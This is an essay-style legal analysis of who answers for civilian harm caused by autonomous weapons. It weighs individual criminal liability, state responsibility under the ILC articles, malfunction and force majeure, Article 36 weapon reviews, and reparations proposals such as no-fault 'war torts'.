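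Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, want judges to adapt the law by recognising "digital subordinates" and "digital co-perpetrators". They prefer this to strict liability, which would punish people without proof of fault. They focus mainly on software that recommends targets to a human, but the proposal would also matter for autonomous weapons. It would sensibly let a court examine how a commander supervised the system. However, it relies on the legal fiction that software can commit crimes, and the ICC's statute bars judges from extending the definition of a crime by analogy. Co-perpetrators also normally share a plan, and software cannot agree to one. If states want to punish reckless supervision of a weapon, a specific offence would be clearer and fairer to defendants.

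### Do human mistakes leave the same gap?

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, argued in 2023 that critics hold machines to a standard that soldiers do not meet. A soldier who attacks a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank" commits no war crime, even if it turns out to be a bus. Heller thinks an accountability gap created by autonomous weapons should worry people only if it is larger than the one that already exists. He expects it to be smaller because he thinks the machines will misidentify fewer targets.

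This exposes a weakness in Human Rights Watch's case. A robot has no intent, so its unlawful strike is more fairly compared with a soldier's honest mistake, for which the soldier does not go to prison, than with a soldier's crime. Human Rights Watch calls the strike a "criminal act", meaning an act that would be a crime if someone did it with intent, and contrasts it with a crime for which a soldier can go to prison. That contrast has some force where a human would not have made the machine's mistake. A soldier who shoots a man with raised hands at ten metres will struggle to plead a mistake. If a munition replaces the soldier, the same killing could be an accident, because its sensor may miss the man's hands.

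Bo accepts that an accountability gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. In *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, her 2025 reply to Heller, she argues that armies often use the word "mistake" for failures of a whole targeting system. An analyst may feel pressed to give a low estimate of casualties, and the commander may rely on it in good faith, so each can blame the other when civilians die. AI adds more people and more steps. She also doubts that anyone can measure which gap is larger, because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and people and machines increasingly make such errors together.

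Heller has the better argument about a single honest mistake, since punishing a blameless captain would not serve justice. Bo's argument is stronger for errors that an army could have found and corrected. The choice between the ICC's strict standard and a recklessness standard also matters most for those errors.

No court had yet tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon when Bo wrote, so she looked to accidents with other automated systems. In some aviation cases, pilots remained responsible even as control moved to the automation. Similarly, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided not to charge the company and later charged the safety driver. Courts may therefore punish the nearest person rather than nobody, and with autonomous weapons that would often be the captain. Bo (2022) makes a programmer's criminal responsibility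 depend on whether the programmer had control. Under that test, investigators would look at the people who trained and tested the software as well as the officer who launched the weapon.

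## What the state answers for

A prosecutor who cannot prove what a captain knew will probably lose the case, but a claim against the captain's state may still succeed. The ICRC's casebook explains that international law traditionally treats violations of the law of war as acts of states, so efforts to stop them must target the state concerned.

### Breach and attribution

The general rules on state responsibility are in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles from a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard them as customary law, which binds all states. Under Article 1, a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits. Under Article 2, a state commits such an act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The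 obligations themselves come from other law, in this case IHL.

An army's conduct is usually simple to attribute to its state because Article 4 makes the conduct of a state's organs the conduct of the state, and the armed forces are an organ. Under Article 7 this remains true when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, so a sergeant who launches a munition against orders still acts for the state. Sassòli's *State responsibility for violations of international humanitarian law* (2002) examines how these articles apply in war. *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Gaeta, 2024) cites him on Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, which makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts" of members of its armed forces. Some lawyers think this covers even soldiers' private acts, because in war it is often unclear whether a soldier is acting for the army.

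None of this requires a guilty individual, so a state can be responsible even when the engineer and the captain each had only half the information that would have saved the bus. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) describe state responsibility as collective in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. It depends on whether the whole arrangement of roles, from design to launch, allowed the state to comply. The arrangement is faulty if, for example, an army's test results never reach its captains.

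### The strike or the decision to launch

The commission's commentary presupposes that an act of the state involves some human action or omission, which is a problem if a machine selected the target. Berenice Boutin, an international lawyer, argued in 2023 that when nobody can intervene after activation, the link between human conduct and the breach is too weak for attribution. She would instead apply the rule in Article 8, which normally deals with private persons, and treat the weapon as acting under the state's direction and control.

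Gaeta replies that attribution never depended on causation. A state cannot physically act, so the law assigns to it what people do in performing its functions. A soldier who launches a munition is performing one of those functions, so the attack is the state's, including any strike that nobody intended. She also finds Boutin's argument inconsistent. Boutin accepts that the decision to field a weapon is a sufficient link to the state when the operator can barely override the weapon, and it is hard to see why the same decision is insufficient when the operator cannot override it at all.

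Article 8 would also make claims harder to win, because it requires a test of control that does not apply to a state's own military. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a paper on cyber weapons, points to the strict version of this test that the International Court of Justice applied in its Nicaragua case. Even financing and equipping an armed group, selecting its targets and planning its operation did not meet it.

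Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, treats the commander's decision as the state's act. She imagines a base with an automatic gun that can recognise armed people approaching. One night, villagers fleeing an attack run towards it carrying machetes and ignore the warnings. In one version, human sentries confirm the threat and the commander authorises fire. In the other, the gun fires by itself. Pacholska finds a breach in the second version because the army could have verified the target and did not. The wrongful act is the commander's decision to use such a gun, and the commander is an organ of the state.

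This supports Sassòli's claim that the law can work through people who are far from the strike. But his warning that humans cannot remain responsible for a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict needs correcting where the state is concerned. Unpredictability may protect a commander from prison, but it strengthens the claim against the state. Pacholska agrees with other scholars that commanders fail in their duty if they launch a weapon without being able to foresee that it will engage only lawful targets.

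Gaeta and Pacholska would reach different results if the commander took care in launching the weapon. If the relevant act is the decision to launch, the state can defend itself by showing that the commander did everything feasible at the time. If the relevant act is the whole attack, a claimant can point to the civilian deaths and argue that the rule against attacking civilians allows no mistakes.

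For future weapons that could change their own rules of operation, Pacholska suggests treating the weapon as an "agent" of the state. She thinks it unfair for a commander to face military justice because a well-tested system malfunctioned in a way few people could understand. She presents the idea as a proposal for new law and denies that it would make the weapon a legal subject, so it does not directly contradict Sassòli. But the proposal seems unnecessary, because the state can be responsible for the launch without any court finding the commander personally at fault.

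### Is a malfunction a breach?

In a 2021 paper for the UN expert group, the United States said that unintended harm to civilians from an equipment malfunction is not in itself a violation of IHL. Switzerland had argued in 2017 that states remain responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons, including those due to malfunction. These positions do not necessarily conflict, because Switzerland's presupposes an unlawful act and leaves open when a malfunction amounts to one.

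What the state answers for depends on the rule. Proportionality concerns the harm that the attacker expected, so a failure that nobody could have expected does not breach it. The duty of precaution requires only feasible care. The main dispute is over the rule that civilians must not be the object of attack, which some lawyers read as a guarantee and others as a ban only on deliberate or careless attacks.

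Pacholska thinks that an honest and reasonable mistake does not breach this rule, and finds modest support in practice. In 2005 the postwar Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had damaged civilian property, but found no breach because the evidence did not suggest that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. Under military manuals in New Zealand and the United States, commanders are also judged by the information they had. In *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on autonomous weapons, Gaeta and Bo take the stricter view. They note that the rule has express exceptions, such as for civilians who take a direct part in the fighting, but none for mistakes. The International Law Commission's articles also do not list error among the circumstances that excuse a breach.

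Bo and colleagues report an intermediate reading, citing Dinstein as well as Sassòli and his co-author Quintin. The ban on making civilians the object of attack may cover only deliberate attacks, but the wording of the ban on indiscriminate attacks has no such limit. This reading is attractive for autonomous weapons because a state would breach the law by launching a munition it cannot reliably direct at a military objective, even if it wished civilians no harm, but not if a well-tested munition failed once for no discoverable reason.

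A state might also plead *force majeure*, which excuses a breach when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control made compliance impossible. Pacholska writes that a simple mechanical failure usually qualifies. Gaeta doubts that an autonomous weapon's errors would often meet the strict conditions. One condition is that the state did not assume the risk, and a state that launches a weapon knowing that 2 launches in 100 go wrong has arguably assumed it. A design flaw differs from a mechanical failure because the state may have breached its duty to review the weapon.

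Accepting every malfunction as an excuse would invite abuse. Pacholska cites UN experts on the war in Yemen, who reported in 2021 that the Saudi-led coalition's investigators frequently blamed "technical error" for civilian losses. The coalition had not visibly changed its procedures in response. It is hard to call an error honest or unforeseen when an army has seen it before and left it uncorrected.

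### Code written in peacetime

Most of the rules on attacks apply only during an armed conflict, but engineers may decide how a weapon will behave years before one begins. Sassòli proposed that IHL should cover all state conduct aimed at having effects in an armed conflict. A defence ministry that ordered software designed to ignore surrender would then break the law by placing the order, perhaps ten years before any war. He acknowledged that states would first have to agree on this interpretation.

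Sassòli's alternative argument, that the state fails to take feasible precautions as soon as war starts, does not depend on their agreement. The state could have corrected the software or left the weapon in storage. Its breach is then a wartime omission, and omissions count as conduct under the commission's articles. The argument is weaker if the flaw was hidden, because the duty covers only what is feasible and a claimant would have to show that proper testing would have revealed the problem.

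Bo and colleagues offer some support for the broader proposal. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. "Military operations" is a broader term than "attacks", so the duty of precaution could extend to the programming phase, though they treat this point as unsettled. Other duties clearly apply in peacetime, including training soldiers in IHL and, for parties to Additional Protocol I, reviewing new weapons under Article 36.

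The Article 36 review is the most direct way around the problem of timing, and Sassòli made an exception for it when he called for agreement on how far IHL applies in peacetime. A state that acquires a munition without reviewing it breaches Article 36 even if it never uses the munition. Heyns, the UN expert, thought that such reviews could make state accountability more important, because states decide which weapons to acquire. He suggested that reviewers might limit where and for how long a weapon operates and require operators to be trained and licensed.

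The duty to review weapons is hard to enforce. According to Bo and colleagues, there are few if any agreed standards for conducting a review, and the duty is not customary law, so it does not bind states outside the Protocol. It is unclear which software changes require a new review, and a weapon that keeps learning might need continuous review. States may keep the results secret, so outsiders rarely know whether a review was adequate. Skipping a review does not directly injure another state, so a claim is unlikely until the weapon has killed someone.

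### When a company wrote the code

A private company's conduct does not normally count as the state's, but it does if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state adopts the conduct as its own. Bo and colleagues give the example of a developer who, as part of a state project, helps build a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective. The state is then responsible for the breach. If the army buys a finished product and fails to review it properly, the state is responsible for that failure rather than for the company's work. It might also be responsible for not regulating the company, under its general duty to ensure respect for IHL, but lawyers disagree about how much that duty requires.

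These distinctions matter less once soldiers have used the weapon, because the launch is the state's conduct whoever wrote the code. Outsourcing the software does not relieve the state of its duty of precaution. The distinctions matter more when a state transfers the weapon abroad. A state that supplies a weapon knowing that the recipient will use it to violate IHL may be responsible for assisting the violation, although lawyers dispute whether it must also intend to help.

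### Getting a state to pay

Heyns told the 2014 ICRC meeting that states had rarely had to stop unlawful conduct or pay compensation for violations of IHL. Even when a state pays, taxpayers bear the cost, and an officer who hid bad test results may keep his job. Reparation therefore cannot replace prosecuting a guilty person, though it may be the only remedy available when nobody is guilty.

The procedure also puts victims at a disadvantage. Under the commission's articles, the injured state normally brings the claim. Other states may also act when the obligation is owed to the international community as a whole, but only in limited circumstances, and they have little incentive to. A bereaved family therefore depends on its government, which may be weak or allied with the attacker. Bodies that can award damages for IHL violations, like the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, are very rare.

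When states do pay, they often avoid admitting a breach. In 2015 a US air strike hit a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which the attackers had mistaken for a building under Taliban control. Pacholska writes that many people considered this an obvious violation of IHL, but the United States made "condolence payments" without accepting legal responsibility.

Evidence is a further obstacle. Gaeta points out that armies already keep secret much of the information needed to judge an attack, and that software even its operator cannot explain would make investigation harder. As one remedy for cyber weapons, Malik and colleagues suggest that governments notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous operation. At most one of the six national bodies they examined could lawfully receive such a notice today.

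The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a more radical solution, "war torts", under which states would have to pay for serious harm without proof of fault. The law of state responsibility already requires fault only if the broken rule does, so her proposal would matter most where IHL excuses an honest mistake or requires only feasible care. The family on the bus would no longer need to prove that the army had tested the sensor badly. The Outer Space Treaty provides a precedent by making a state liable for damage that its space objects cause to other states.

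A state that had to pay for every such accident would also have a financial reason to test its weapons thoroughly and keep them away from civilians. Human Rights Watch objects that no-fault compensation assigns no blame. That objection applies here too, but it is a reason to keep prosecutions alongside payments to families. A bigger difficulty is that states would have to accept the liability by treaty, and those that now pay only when they choose to, without admitting a breach, have little reason to agree.
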